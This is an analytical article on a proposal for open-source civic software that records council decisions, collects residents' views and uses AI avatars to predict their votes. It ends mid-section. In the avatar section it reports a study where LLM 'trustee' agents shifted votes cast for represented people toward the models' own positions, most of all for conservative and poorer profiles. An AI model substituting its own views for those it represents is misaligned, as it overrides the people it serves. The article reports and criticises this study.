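# Nils Gilman and Ben Cerveny's "Tomorrow's Democracy Is Open Source": continuous public participation through publicly owned software

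## The essay's argument and how it was received

*Tomorrow's Democracy Is Open Source* is an essay by Nils Gilman and Ben Cerveny in Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. It proposes software that would let city residents follow every matter before their council and register an opinion on each one, all year round. In time, an AI model of each resident's politics would work out most of those opinions for them. Gilman and Cerveny expect somebody to build such software whether or not it is a good idea, so they want it to be publicly owned and open source, with code that anyone may read and reuse.

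The essay came out on September 12, 2023, according to Noema's author page, *Nils Gilman*. The link directory Better World Info gives the same date in its list *Open Source*, written day first as "12.09.23". ChatGPT was then less than a year old. Gilman and Cerveny name ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the large language models (LLMs) they have in mind. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on text and can summarise, answer questions and predict responses.

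Gilman has a doctorate in history from Berkeley, and his first book was about modernization theory in Cold War America, but he says in Roueché's interview *Nils Gilman*, "I've never been an academic." He spent six and a half years at software companies, seven as a consultant to American intelligence agencies and four as chief of staff to Berkeley's chancellor before he joined the Institute in 2017. He was still its chief operating officer in May 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Oral History Interview with Nils Gilman* (2025). More recent profiles, including the World Health Summit's *Nils Gilman*, list him as senior advisor to the Institute and deputy editor of Noema.

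Cerveny is a designer. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Ben Cerveny* credits him with helping to design the online game that turned into the photo-sharing site Flickr, and with naming it. He later ran a studio whose data visualization app, Planetary, went to the Smithsonian, and he co-founded the Foundation for Public Code, a Dutch nonprofit that helps public administrations build open software together. Gilman helped run the organisation that was building the software and helped edit the magazine that announced it, while Cerveny led a body that promotes the kind of ownership the essay recommends. The essay is therefore partly a pitch for work its authors were already involved in, though that doesn't count against its argument.

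### Why residents don't follow the council

Gilman and Cerveny begin their diagnosis with a joke supposedly made by Oscar Wilde: "The trouble with socialism is that it takes too many evenings." They apply it to every kind of participation, arguing that few people want to spend their free time on zoning law or utility regulation.

Wilde may never have made the joke that Gilman and Cerveny repeat. Harvard Magazine's *Chapter & Verse* (2007) printed a request from Wayles Browne, a linguist at Cornell, for its source. In *a question about Dostoevsky and prisons*, Browne (2012) told a mailing list of Slavic scholars that no one had yet found the line in Wilde's works. Gilman and Cerveny hedge the attribution ("is often said to have remarked") and then explain what Wilde meant by it, but their argument does not depend on who made the joke.

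The serious version comes from the economist Anthony Downs, whose 1957 book *An Economic Theory of Democracy* applied cost and benefit to voters. Write the value of informed participation as

p × B − C

where p is the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome, B is what the better outcome is worth to that person, and C is the cost of finding out which outcome is better and then voting for it. Suppose a council decision is worth $500 to a resident, whose vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling it. The expected gain is 5 cents. Against that stands an hour with the planning department's report. Even 5 cents is generous, because the reading pays only if it changes the resident's mind; if it does so one time in ten, the hour earns half a cent. Downs called the result rational ignorance: staying uninformed because learning costs more than one person's vote is likely to gain.

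Gilman and Cerveny take Downs's argument to its extreme conclusion, that it is "irrational" to vote at all. Many people vote anyway, which counts against the formula, and in 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for the sense of civic duty. Duty may get someone to vote, but it probably does less to get them to read a planning report. So Downs's argument about learning, which the essay needs, holds up better than his argument about turnout.

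The result depends heavily on what B includes, though, and the $500 counts only the reader's own gain. In a city of 50,000 people, a decision worth $500 to each is worth $25 million in total, and one ten-thousandth of that is $2,500, a good return on an hour's reading. Even for a resident who gives each neighbour's interests a hundredth of the weight of their own, the figure is about $25. These figures assume that one option is better for everyone and that an hour's reading will reveal it. Both assumptions may be false in a dispute over parking. Still, long odds make ignorance rational only if the voter is also fairly selfish or doubts that the reading would help.

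Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013) raises a different problem. Long odds can explain why people don't read up on politics only if they know the odds are long. If they don't know, their ignorance has some other cause and needs a different remedy. Making information easier to get helps someone who has decided that an hour's reading isn't worth it, but it does little for someone who already feels well enough informed and so has no reason to open a new app.

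Gilman and Cerveny also cite as an authority the political scientist Samuel Popkin, whom they credit with popularising the phrase "low information" voter in 1991. In their account, voters sensibly decline to study the issues and fall back on "their own more instinctive judgments". Popkin took a more favourable view of voters than this suggests. In *The Reasoning Voter*, he analysed presidential primary campaigns from 1976, 1980 and 1984 and argued that voters make informed, logical choices, and that even trivial-looking campaigns give them a surprising amount of information. His own term was low-information *rationality*, a way of combining, with little effort, what people learn from daily life, the news and past experience. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate* retells his example of President Gerald Ford, who bit into a tamale without removing the husk while campaigning in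 Texas in 1976. Popkin held that this gave Mexican American voters good reason to be suspicious of Ford. The article also criticises early work on such shortcuts for paying little attention to how they can mislead.

Gilman and Cerveny give the example of voters who could contrast Bill Clinton's fondness for McDonald's with George H. W. Bush, "who reportedly did not know what a barcode was". But Bush's press secretary said he had seen barcode scanners many times. The Associated Press reporter Christopher Connell tracked down the company that had shown Bush a scanner at a grocers' convention in February 1992 (*AP Was There*). It was a new model that could read a label torn into five pieces, and that feature amazed him. Time's *Why There Aren’t Supermarket Scanner Moments Anymore* describes the barcode story as one of the most persistent myths in American political history.

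None of these errors affects the arithmetic. If anything, the barcode story helps Gilman and Cerveny, since a shortcut that misleads voters is a reason to want better information. The loose reading of Popkin is a bigger problem for them, because if voters already reason well from small cues, they have less need of new software. But Popkin's cues came from presidential campaigns, with months of advertising and press coverage. Hardly anyone runs commercials about an amendment to the building code, so residents have few such cues when forming an opinion on one.

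### Why councillors don't know what residents want

The less familiar half of Gilman and Cerveny's diagnosis is that councillors are "almost as ignorant" of what residents want as residents are of the questions before the council. They focus on "mesoscale" jurisdictions, mid-sized cities of about 50,000 to 500,000 people, where a councillor has too many constituents to know personally and too little money to poll them. In Santa Monica, California, each councillor represents around 13,000 people and earns roughly $21,000 a year, about the median for the 88 cities of Los Angeles County. Spending ten minutes with each constituent would take more than 2,100 hours, or a year of full-time work. Councillors therefore judge opinion by the vocal residents who attend meetings, though everyone knows that those who attend are unrepresentative.

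That is plausible, but Gilman and Cerveny don't measure it. The figures on constituents and pay show that councillors lack the means to find out what residents think, but not how far off their guesses are. A long-serving councillor might guess quite well, in which case a stream of data from an app would add less than Gilman and Cerveny hope.

The two kinds of ignorance also have different causes. Residents could find out what the council is doing but have little incentive to. Councillors do have an incentive to learn what residents think, but they lack the budget. A cheap way of collecting opinions deals directly with the councillors' problem, but it helps with the residents' problem only if giving an opinion takes almost no effort.

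Both halves of the diagnosis treat the evening meeting mainly as a burden, a view the philosopher Peter Railton disputes. In a passage quoted by the political theorist Peter Levine, Railton grants that "Oscar Wilde is still right" and that giving people more say still takes "many, many meetings". But he argues that people in a meeting deliberate together and become able to act as a group, which is more than the sum of what each would do alone. An app that adds up individual opinions supplies only the sum. Gilman and Cerveny partly address this point. Their possible safeguards include requiring users to hear both sides before they respond, and pairing the software with citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot deliberate in person, though these safeguards would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

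### The proposal

Gilman and Cerveny propose Open Insight, a set of civic software tools that they say the Berggruen Institute is prototyping. One tool would turn a council's published minutes into an explorable history of its decisions, linked to the passages of law that each decision changed. Another would be a phone app where residents mark their position on coming votes and councillors see the anonymous totals. A later tool might be a political avatar, a continuously updated model of one person's political preferences that predicts their view on a new issue. All of it would be public code, meaning open-source software for public purposes that also meets standards of explanation, governance and upkeep. The results would at first be recommendations to elected officials, and Gilman and Cerveny write that their model "supplements and enriches" electoral democracy rather than replacing it.

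Gilman and Cerveny are less sure where continuous participation might lead. They call it "a revolution in the very nature of democracy" and sketch a future in which residents approve whatever their avatars recommend and councils defer to the result. They argue against leaving the software unbuilt, whether a reader finds this future "a dream or a nightmare", because a private vendor would then build it.

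Gilman and Cerveny would start by making participation advisory, but they don't mention that this gives people less reason to take part. A councillor can ignore a recommendation, so, other things being equal, an opinion given through the app is less likely to decide anything than a binding vote, which lowers p in Downs's formula. To attract people who now stay away, the app would have to rely almost entirely on reducing C, the time and effort of taking part. Summaries and alerts can reduce C only so far when a council takes up dozens of items a month. The avatar, which the essay introduces as a "wild possibility", is therefore the part of the proposal that addresses the problem in the joke about evenings.

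### The response

The essay seems to have received little attention. The Berggruen Institute lists it among the outputs of its *Renovating Democracy* theme, but no scholarly work appears to cite it. PenguinCoder shared it with a free-software community on Lemmy, a network of link-sharing forums, in a post of the same title that received 11 comments and a score of 98. One commenter linked to the Wikipedia article on liquid democracy and said that Pirate parties were already using it.

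A longer reply came from a user of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The writer describes the article being answered as a plan for software that fits into existing democratic processes and builds a profile of each user to predict their votes, which matches this essay. The writer liked the idea of voting issue by issue but disliked tying the software to existing institutions, and suggested founding a political party instead. Registered voters would propose, discuss and vote on actions through the party's open-source software, and the party's elected members would have to follow the results. Members who disobeyed would lose their places, and voters would leave a party that tolerated them. This plan would not require changing the constitution or persuading a city hall to adopt the software. The writer thought the predictive profile was unnecessary and saw more value in AI summaries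 of legislative documents.

A commenter there replied that this sounded like reinventing liquid democracy, a term the author admitted not knowing. Schneier (2023), in *December’s Reimagining Democracy Workshop*, defines liquid democracy as a system in which everyone has a vote and may either cast it or assign it to another person as a proxy. Rutt, in *Liquid Democracy*, explains that the system allows proxies because most voters will lack the time or interest to vote on every issue.

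The commenter also said that Germany's Pirate Party made its internal decisions by liquid democracy, but its members in the Berlin parliament still often split evenly. An Australian party, Senator Online, had been trying something similar since 2007 without success. The commenter added that a senator, whose whole job is politics, needs a staff to cast informed votes, so a public that votes on everything might end up following YouTube influencers and whoever can pay for a marketing campaign.

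Gilman and Cerveny's proposal works differently from liquid democracy, so the criticism that it is "just liquid democracy" is mistaken. Liquid democracy saves voters time by letting them delegate to someone they trust, who studies the issue and casts a real vote. The essay would instead save time by having a software avatar predict what a resident would think from what the resident has said before. The prediction goes to a council that remains free to disregard it. A human proxy may drift away from the voter's views, but can also read a report on the issue and learn something the voter didn't know. Because the avatar relies on past statements, it may stay closer to the resident's old opinions but miss how the report would have changed them.

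Unlike the essay's plan, the LessWrong party would have its users' votes bind somebody. But it would also take more of its users' free time, because it dropped both the proxy and the prediction and would ask them to do the work themselves. The commenter's remark about the senator's staff therefore applies fully to the party.

None of these critics asked who would do the designing. Gilman came close to the question in his interview with Roueché, which took place after Donald Trump's re-election and was mostly about other work. Roueché repeated a remark made at one of the Institute's own conferences, that the event was just what conservative rural communities fear, a room of technocrats making decisions for them. Gilman replied that the Institute has "an unquestionably elite theory of change". He added that real change usually also needs pressure from below, as in the American civil rights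 movement, which had Thurgood Marshall in the courts and Martin Luther King leading the March on Washington.

An elite institute can build a tool for mass participation without contradiction, since the people who start a reform need not be the ones who hold power after it. But the essay's invitation to help with the prototype is addressed to "municipal legislators", and the larger plan is for a network of cities and states to develop the software together. Residents take part as users whose opinions the app collects. By Gilman's own account of how change happens, this plan leaves out half of what is needed, and the small response suggests that the missing half had not emerged on its own.

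## Recording a council's decisions and collecting residents' views

Gilman and Cerveny plan to build Open Insight's record of council decisions first, because the phone app draws on it.

### From minutes to a decision graph

The software works from the minutes that councils publish online. Suppose a council votes 4 to 3 for Ordinance 310, which cuts the parking required for each new apartment near a train station from two spaces to one. The city posts the minutes as a PDF, and the software downloads them.

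A machine-learning model then reads the PDF and extracts the proposal, the date, the councillor who moved it and the seven votes. The same person may appear as "Ms Ortiz", "Vice Mayor Ortiz" and "the mover", so the model has to link all three names to one person.

The results go into a decision graph, a database that links meetings, proposals, votes, people and the passages of law they changed. Ortiz has a single entry, with links to everything she has moved or voted on. Ordinance 310 links to the meeting, the seven votes and earlier ordinances on parking. lyonwj's *Introducing legis-graph* describes a similar graph for the US Congress, but it starts from structured files from the website GovTrack. Many cities offer only prose minutes, so Gilman and Cerveny need machine learning to turn them into similar structured data.

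The last step depends on codification, which means adding an ordinance to the city's legal code after the council passes it. Ordinance 310 might reduce the number of parking spaces required by section 9.28(b) of the zoning code from two to one. The software attaches the ordinance to that section, along with the old wording and the date. A resident who wonders why the new building next door has so little parking can open the section, see that it used to require two spaces, and follow the link to the vote.

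American city codes commonly print the numbers of the relevant ordinances after each section, so part of this trail already exists. Tracing an ordinance back to the argument before the vote is much harder, and minutes often omit it. Gilman and Cerveny would therefore add press coverage, public reactions and the activities of political action committees, which raise money for campaigns. For a vote on newly acquired city land, they would also show the site's past uses and what nearby jurisdictions decided about similar plots. They expect civil servants to choose the relevant context case by case, perhaps with help from an LLM. That creates recurring work for the small governments they have in mind and gives staff some influence over what residents read before they respond.

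### What law can borrow from software

Gilman and Cerveny compare city law to the code of a large program that many people change at once, and suggest borrowing a technique called continuous integration. They conflate two things that programmers treat as separate.

Version control keeps every past state of a set of files. Each time programmers save a change, the system records who made it and when, usually with a note on the reason. Git, the most widely used version control system, has a command named "blame" that shows who last changed each line of a file, and in which saved change. Tracing section 9.28(b) back to Ordinance 310 works the same way, with an ordinance in place of the saved change.

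In continuous integration, which relies on version control, developers merge their changes into the shared program often, typically at least once a day, and each merge sets off automatic tests. A test runs part of the program on an input whose right answer the developers already know. One for a parking-fee calculator might check that three hours at $2 an hour comes to $6. If a change breaks the calculator, the test fails within minutes.

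Version control alone would let a reader trace any passage of law to the vote behind it, though Gilman and Cerveny credit continuous integration with this. Continuous integration adds testing, which has little equivalent in law. Suppose the council also passes an Ordinance 311, which requires every new apartment building to have a driveway with room for two cars per apartment. It edits a different chapter, so version control would merge the two ordinances without a warning. A builder near the station would then face one rule requiring one space and another that in effect requires two. Good tests would probably catch a contradiction like that in a program, but the city would depend on its lawyer, who might not notice it.

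Software can check a law for references to repealed sections, and a city can write its fee schedule as a program and run it on sample households. But nobody can run Ordinance 310 to find out whether it will lower rents or fill the side streets with parked cars, and councillors may disagree about which results would count as failure. Gilman and Cerveny list "simulation of legislative consequences" among the tools they would like, but they don't describe how it would work. Their hope that law can adapt much faster depends on such a tool, though a searchable history of the law would be useful without one.

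### Systems already in use

Programmers had been building parts of such a record for more than a decade when the essay appeared. Mjumbe Poe created Councilmatic in Philadelphia in 2011, and the company DataMade adapted it for Chicago in 2013, according to the Participatory Politics Foundation's *Announcing Councilmatic and NYC Councilmatic*. The foundation launched a New York version in 2015, with the text of all city legislation, plain-language summaries and pages for council members and committees. DataMade's *Chicago Councilmatic* offers a database that updates nightly. But Councilmatic needs structured data on legislation, and the foundation said most American cities had no openly available source of it.

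Automatic transcription partly gets around this gap because it needs only a recording of the meeting. Two years before the essay, *Council Data Project* (Brown, 2021) described open-source software that transcribed meetings with Google's speech recognition. The LocalView collection holds transcripts of more than 100,000 American council meetings since 2006, according to MIT CCC's *Scaffolding*.

OpenCouncil, in Greece, comes closest to the record that Gilman and Cerveny describe. It launched in Chania in 2025 and has spread to ten municipalities with more than a million residents, according to Innovation in Politics' *OpenCouncil*. It turns a recording into a transcript with the speakers identified, summaries, and video clips sorted by topic. Residents can get alerts about their neighbourhood by text message, WhatsApp or email. The code is open source, and Schema Labs' *OpenCouncil* (2024)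 lists a feature that links each decision to its official publication on Diavgeia, the Greek government's transparency portal.

OpenCouncil also publishes the clearest error rates. In 2026 the project released a speech-recognition model adapted to Greek council meetings. On excerpts from 117 meetings, OpenCouncil reports a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the reference transcript) of 18%. In a smaller test on surnames and place names, the rate was 44%, compared with 33% for the best commercial system. Most of these errors replace one name with another, so the result looks plausible. The project has not separately tested numbers, dates or amounts.

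These figures describe one model's raw output. OpenCouncil doesn't say that its daily service runs on this model, and people correct the transcripts it publishes. Still, a decision graph especially needs names and numbers to be right. Turning Ortiz into Ortega, for example, can credit the wrong person with a speech. Errors also add up along the chain from minutes to law. If each of the four steps were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, nearly one chain in five would contain a mistake. Gilman and Cerveny seem aware of the danger, since they call testing for accuracy, bias and misinformation perhaps the largest hurdle to public bodies adopting the tools.

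In Britain, Open Council Network has wider coverage but publishes less about its errors. Open Council Network's *CivicOS for councils* describes a structured record of meetings and decisions from more than 200 councils. Bond (2025), in *Building trusting citizen relationships with the help of AI*, explains that the service turns recordings and report packs into 300-word summaries and sends them through weekly emails and local Reddit groups. About 30,000 people a week were reading the summaries in March 2025. Sending summaries to places where people already read addresses rational ignorance better than waiting for them to open a council website, although the number of readers doesn't show how much they learned.

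Bond reports that early versions made things up and that better models soon reduced the problem. Open Council Network's *AI-generated content and accuracy* (2026) warns that summaries can still leave out details, merge separate topics or state things the source doesn't support, but gives no rate for these errors. It also notes that a council may discuss an earlier decision without taking a new one. Software that missed this distinction would add a nonexistent vote to the graph.

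None of these three services appears to attach votes to each paragraph of city law. Open Council Network sells a tool that gives a permanent web address and a version history to every clause of a council's constitution, the rulebook for how the council works. The Living Library's *The Art of Making City Code Beautiful* describes an older network of websites that made city codes easier to read. Searchable decisions and readable laws therefore already exist separately, and joining them would be the newest part of Open Insight's record.

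### Summarising what legislators have done

A graph can summarize a politician's positions poorly even if each of its links is accurate. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) offers some evidence on this from 138 members of the Swiss parliament, drawn from six parties. For each member and policy topic, an LLM built a graph from speeches, votes and party documents dated 2003 to 2023. The graph linked documents to policies, votes and the groups of people affected.

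An AI agent for each lawmaker then consulted the graphs and wrote a position on national ballot proposals from 2024 to 2026. Another model combined the positions of each party's agents into a short joint statement and revised it over five rounds of feedback from the agents. Gudiño-Rosero sorted the lawmakers into factions by voting record and counted how many factions' agents rated the statement as mostly representing them. The agents also rated the party's official press release in the same way.

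The joint statement clearly covered more factions than the press release on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centrist Die Mitte. It did so on only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party. Press releases are easy to beat on this measure, since parties write them partly to look united. The rating agents also came from the graphs being tested, so Gudiño-Rosero compared their ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' actual speeches on those proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.25 for Die Mitte and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party.

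When Gudiño-Rosero repeated the main test with the speech-based ratings, Die Mitte kept its advantage, on 6 of 7 proposals, but the liberal FDP's fell from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7. The summaries seem more reliable for some parties than for others, and a reader could not tell from the text which parties those are. A city council would probably give the software less material than a national parliament does, and a councillor whose record the software distorted would have good reason to oppose the whole system.

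### Asking residents before the vote

In the weeks before the vote on Ordinance 310, a resident could use the app to read the ordinance's history, see how their councillor had voted on earlier parking ordinances and record their own position. The app would add that position to the councillor's chart of anonymous totals.

Taiwan is a counterexample to Gilman and Cerveny's claim that there had been "no serious efforts" to automate the integration of constituents' opinions into lawmaking. After the Sunflower Movement protests of 2014, the government invited the hacker community g0v to design a way to involve the public in policymaking. The result, vTaiwan, combined in-person meetings with Polis, an open-source program for collecting opinions. Polis users write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The program then groups people who vote similarly and picks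 out statements that win support across the groups.

Wasik reports in *Mayor Mamdani, Here’s What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice* that vTaiwan took up more than 28 issues between 2016 and 2024, and that 80% of them led to government action. In one case, 450 participants agreed within weeks on recommendations for online alcohol sales, an issue that had been stuck for years. Wasik has overseen Polis projects for close to a decade and is hardly neutral, but vTaiwan was plainly a serious effort. There were smaller efforts in the United States, such as Councilmatic's New York site, which took public comments on bills and asked council offices to promise a reply at least once a month.

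vTaiwan supports only a narrower version of the claim. Polis sorts opinions automatically, but people still turn the results into rules. vTaiwan also handled 28 issues in eight years, or three or four a year, each important enough to attract many participants. Gilman and Cerveny want residents' views on every item before the council, and vTaiwan doesn't show that people would supply them.

After the essay appeared, Bowling Green, Kentucky, a city of about 75,000, used Polis for a three-week consultation on its long-term future, and about 10% of residents took part. Wasik describes the work this involved, with volunteers carrying iPads to soup kitchens, flea markets and the line at the motor vehicle office. The GovLab reported in September 2026 on how planners used the responses in a 25-year plan. No city could send out volunteers for every parking ordinance, so an app that covered all of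 them would probably draw less than 10% of residents.

### How much 1,300 answers are worth

Suppose the app does reach 10%, so that 1,300 of a councillor's 13,000 constituents respond on Ordinance 310. That sounds better than most opinion polls. But a pollster chooses people at random, and the app's users choose themselves. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error:

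error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of people who respond, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole population (0.5 if the population splits evenly), and ρ is the correlation between responding and holding a given opinion. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to respond, ρ and the error are both zero.

Meng uses ρ = 0.05 as an illustration because it looks so small. With that value and f = 0.1, the square root is 3 and the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075. An evenly divided district would then appear to favour the ordinance by 57.5% to 42.5%. A small difference in response rates is enough to produce this error, with 11.5% of supporters and 8.5% of opponents responding.

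A random sample of n people has a typical squared error of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well, which is approximately

effective sample size = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the app this is (0.1/0.9) × 400, or about 44 people. Doubling the number of users raises it only to 100, while halving ρ raises it to about 178. Meng also warns that having more data can make people surer of a wrong result. A councillor who treated the 1,300 answers as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of under 3 points, when the result is off by 7.5.

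The error in the councillor's chart depends on ρ, which Meng estimated at about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 presidential election. A correlation of that size would shift the chart by less than one point. ρ could be much larger in a local dispute, where the people who live beside the proposed building have a strong reason to respond and most others have almost none. A city can't estimate ρ from the app's data alone, because the data includes only people who responded. Meng could calculate it because the election later revealed the true result, but no count of all residents' views follows a council vote. A city could estimate ρ by occasionally running a random survey alongside the app, though Gilman and Cerveny want the app partly because such cities can't afford polls.

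Even the equivalent of a random sample of 44 people may be better than what councillors have now. Suppose 30 people speak at the meeting and 24 of them oppose the ordinance, in a district that is evenly split. By the same arithmetic, their testimony is about as informative as a random sample of three people. The app could therefore be a poor poll and still improve on testimony at meetings, as long as nobody presents its totals as the will of the district.

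### Representative or anonymous

Demographic data would help correct the totals. Suppose homeowners are half the district's residents but 80% of the app's users, and 30% of homeowners and 70% of renters support the ordinance. The raw total shows 38% support. If the software weights each group by its share of the population, the figure becomes 50%, which is right if the renters on the app think like the renters who aren't.

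Gilman and Cerveny recognise that without demographic data, politicians may doubt that the totals are representative, but that detailed data could reveal who holds which opinion. If a councillor can sort 1,300 users by six age bands, two sexes, ten neighbourhoods and whether they own or rent, there are 240 groups, with an average of between five and six people in each. Some will contain only one person, and any councillor who knows the neighbourhood can work out who that is and see their opinion. If everyone in a larger group agrees, the councillor can also tell what each member thinks.

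Gilman and Cerveny leave it to public discussion whether to collect the data at all, and to each community whether anyone besides politicians should see the results. As a middle course, the software could use the data to correct the total and show the councillor only the corrected figure, with no way to sort it. This would protect residents from the councillor, but whoever runs the app would still hold a list of people and their political opinions. The operator would need a list like this anyway, at least for a time, to check that users live in the city and have only one account each.

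### What became of Open Insight

A pilot might have shown how residents and councillors felt about these choices. No release, pilot city or code repository for Open Insight has turned up. Cerveny's profile at the Berggruen Institute lists the essay but doesn't mention the software.

The Berggruen Institute has since promoted a state programme with similar aims. Its *Engaged California* describes an online "listening at scale" tool that California's Office of Data and Innovation developed, inspired by Taiwan. The pilot asked survivors of the 2025 Los Angeles fires about recovery, and AI tools helped turn their comments into recommendations. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, praises the speed and civility of the exercise but finds that the participants were not truly representative. He recommends recruiting partly by random selection and paying participants,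 which the state could not do directly in the pilot. He also thinks brief written exchanges can show what people prefer but generally can't settle hard trade-offs.

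## Predicting residents' votes with a political avatar

Even with the app, a resident who wants a say on Ordinance 310 has to read about parking and pick a side. The political avatar would do most of that work, though Gilman and Cerveny give the idea only a few paragraphs.

### How the avatar would learn

Suppose a resident called Dana has used the app for a year. She has supported two apartment buildings near the station and opposed a parking garage. When Ordinance 310 comes up, the avatar predicts that she will support it, citing her usual preference for housing over parking. Dana records her opposition instead, because her mother visits by car and can't walk far. The avatar updates its model of her and should do better on the next ordinance that affects people who have trouble walking. Gilman and Cerveny expect the predictions to become more accurate over many such rounds, leaving Dana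 with less and less to do.

Gilman and Cerveny suggest that the avatar might also draw on "implicitly understood" opinions. They don't explain the phrase, but it could include opinions inferred from which articles Dana opens. Such data would speed up the avatar's learning but make its mistakes harder to correct, since Dana may not know that opening an article counted as an opinion.

The cycle depends on people reading what they approve. Suppose the avatar is right on 80 items out of 100, and Dana checks ten at random and approves the other 90 unread. She will find about two of the 20 mistakes. The app then records 98 approvals, so the avatar appears 98% accurate, and it learns from 18 wrong answers as if Dana had confirmed them.

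### Automated direct democracy

Gilman and Cerveny imagine an extreme case in which every resident uses the app and is so happy with their avatar that they automatically approve every recommendation. Representatives are so sure the results express the "general will" that they always defer to them. Politicians would then draft laws, submit them to the avatars and carry out whatever passed.

The general will is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's term, from *The Social Contract* (1762), for what citizens want when they ask what is good for the whole community. Gilman and Cerveny call their endpoint "radically democratic" because policy would respond to that will on every question. They also call it paradoxical because humans would no longer take part in the decisions.

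Rousseau distinguished the general will from the "will of all", the sum of what people want for themselves. The sum of avatars' predictions looks more like the will of all, unless residents have been answering as citizens, but Dana, for one, was thinking of her mother. Rousseau also denied that anyone could represent another person's will, which seems to rule out a software proxy as much as a member of parliament.

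The conditions also undermine one another, because once residents approve everything automatically, councillors can't use that approval to judge whether the avatars are right, and they lose their best reason to defer. Universal adoption is also unlikely. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for voting their funds' shares, only 2% of those eligible signed up. Choosing a policy once is less work than training an avatar, though people may care more about their street than about a fund's votes.

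### How accurately models predict people

César Hidalgo proposed a software agent for every voter in 2018, before the essay was published. He called the idea augmented democracy. The agents would let people take part in decisions more often and in finer detail than elections allow. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo later tested part of the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Their 2024 paper is the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis.

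Volunteers on a website chose between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies in the candidates' programmes. The data covers 8,719 choices by 267 people. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six LLMs on the choices of half the participants, together with details such as their age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of details.

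The best model, Llama 2, was right 77% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule couldn't choose between them, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time, so their predictions evidently reflected more than party loyalty.

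These models are several generations old, so newer ones may exceed 77%. More importantly, unlike the avatar, they had no record of the earlier choices of the people whose views they predicted. In effect, they predicted Dana's view from the views of people like her. An avatar that learned from her own record should do better. Fulay and colleagues cite evidence that long interviews make predictions of people's survey answers more accurate and less biased, but these interviews take a lot of people's time.

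All six models were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for college graduates than for other people, even after the researchers balanced the training data. For several models, more than 30% of the answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals.

Uneven accuracy can matter more than low accuracy. If s is the true share of supporters, a the share of supporters the avatars get right and b the share of opponents they get right, then

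reported support = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Suppose 55% of residents support Ordinance 310. If the avatars are right for 80% of the residents on each side, they predict 53% support: 44% from supporters they read correctly and 9% from opponents they misread. Equal error rates shrink the majority but don't reverse it, provided the avatars are right more than half the time. If they are instead right for 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents, they predict about 41% + 7% = 48% support, and the ordinance fails. Average accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.5%, so a city that checked only the average would miss the problem.

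Finding the two rates would require a random survey, as would checking the app's totals. But predictions could make a small survey more accurate. In Brazil, a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. When the researchers added model predictions for some of the other participants, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

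The "population" in this test was a group of volunteers, not Brazil's population. Still, extending the results of a small random survey looks like a better use of prediction for a city that can't afford to poll everyone, and it doesn't require a detailed model of each resident. Gudiño-Rosero similarly suggests that such systems could collect less personal data if a few demographic details are enough to estimate the collective result.

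### Predicting opinions or judging interests

The essay's avatar at first predicts a resident's "likely thoughts", but eventually it "represents their interests". These are different jobs, because a resident's opinions and interests may differ. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' opinions a delegate, and one who uses independent judgement a trustee.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic play both parts for 100 fictional Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well a "yes" or a "no" would serve that person over time. One version combined the scores like this:

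total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Suppose a model scores a "yes" on Ordinance 310 at 40 for Dana in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a "no" at 60 and 50. With α at 0.8, "no" wins by 58 to 46. With α at 0.2, "yes" wins by 64 to 52. Whoever sets α can therefore change Dana's vote without changing the model's scores.

On contested policies, a long-term trustee's votes moved towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the model's own position 19% of the time under the delegate and nearly 62% under the trustee. For Democratic profiles, the match fell from 92% to 86%. Votes also shifted much more for profiles with incomes under $50,000 than for those with incomes over $100,000.

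The trustees did move closer to expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and carbon emissions. But the models' own positions already agreed with the experts on all of these policies, so the shift could reflect either better judgement or a stronger pull towards those positions. Because the voters were fictional, the experiment doesn't show how accurately either approach would represent real people. It does suggest that conservative and poorer residents would lose most if an avatar drifted from predicting opinions to trying to improve on them, because they would have the most corrections to make.

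### Agents that argue for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

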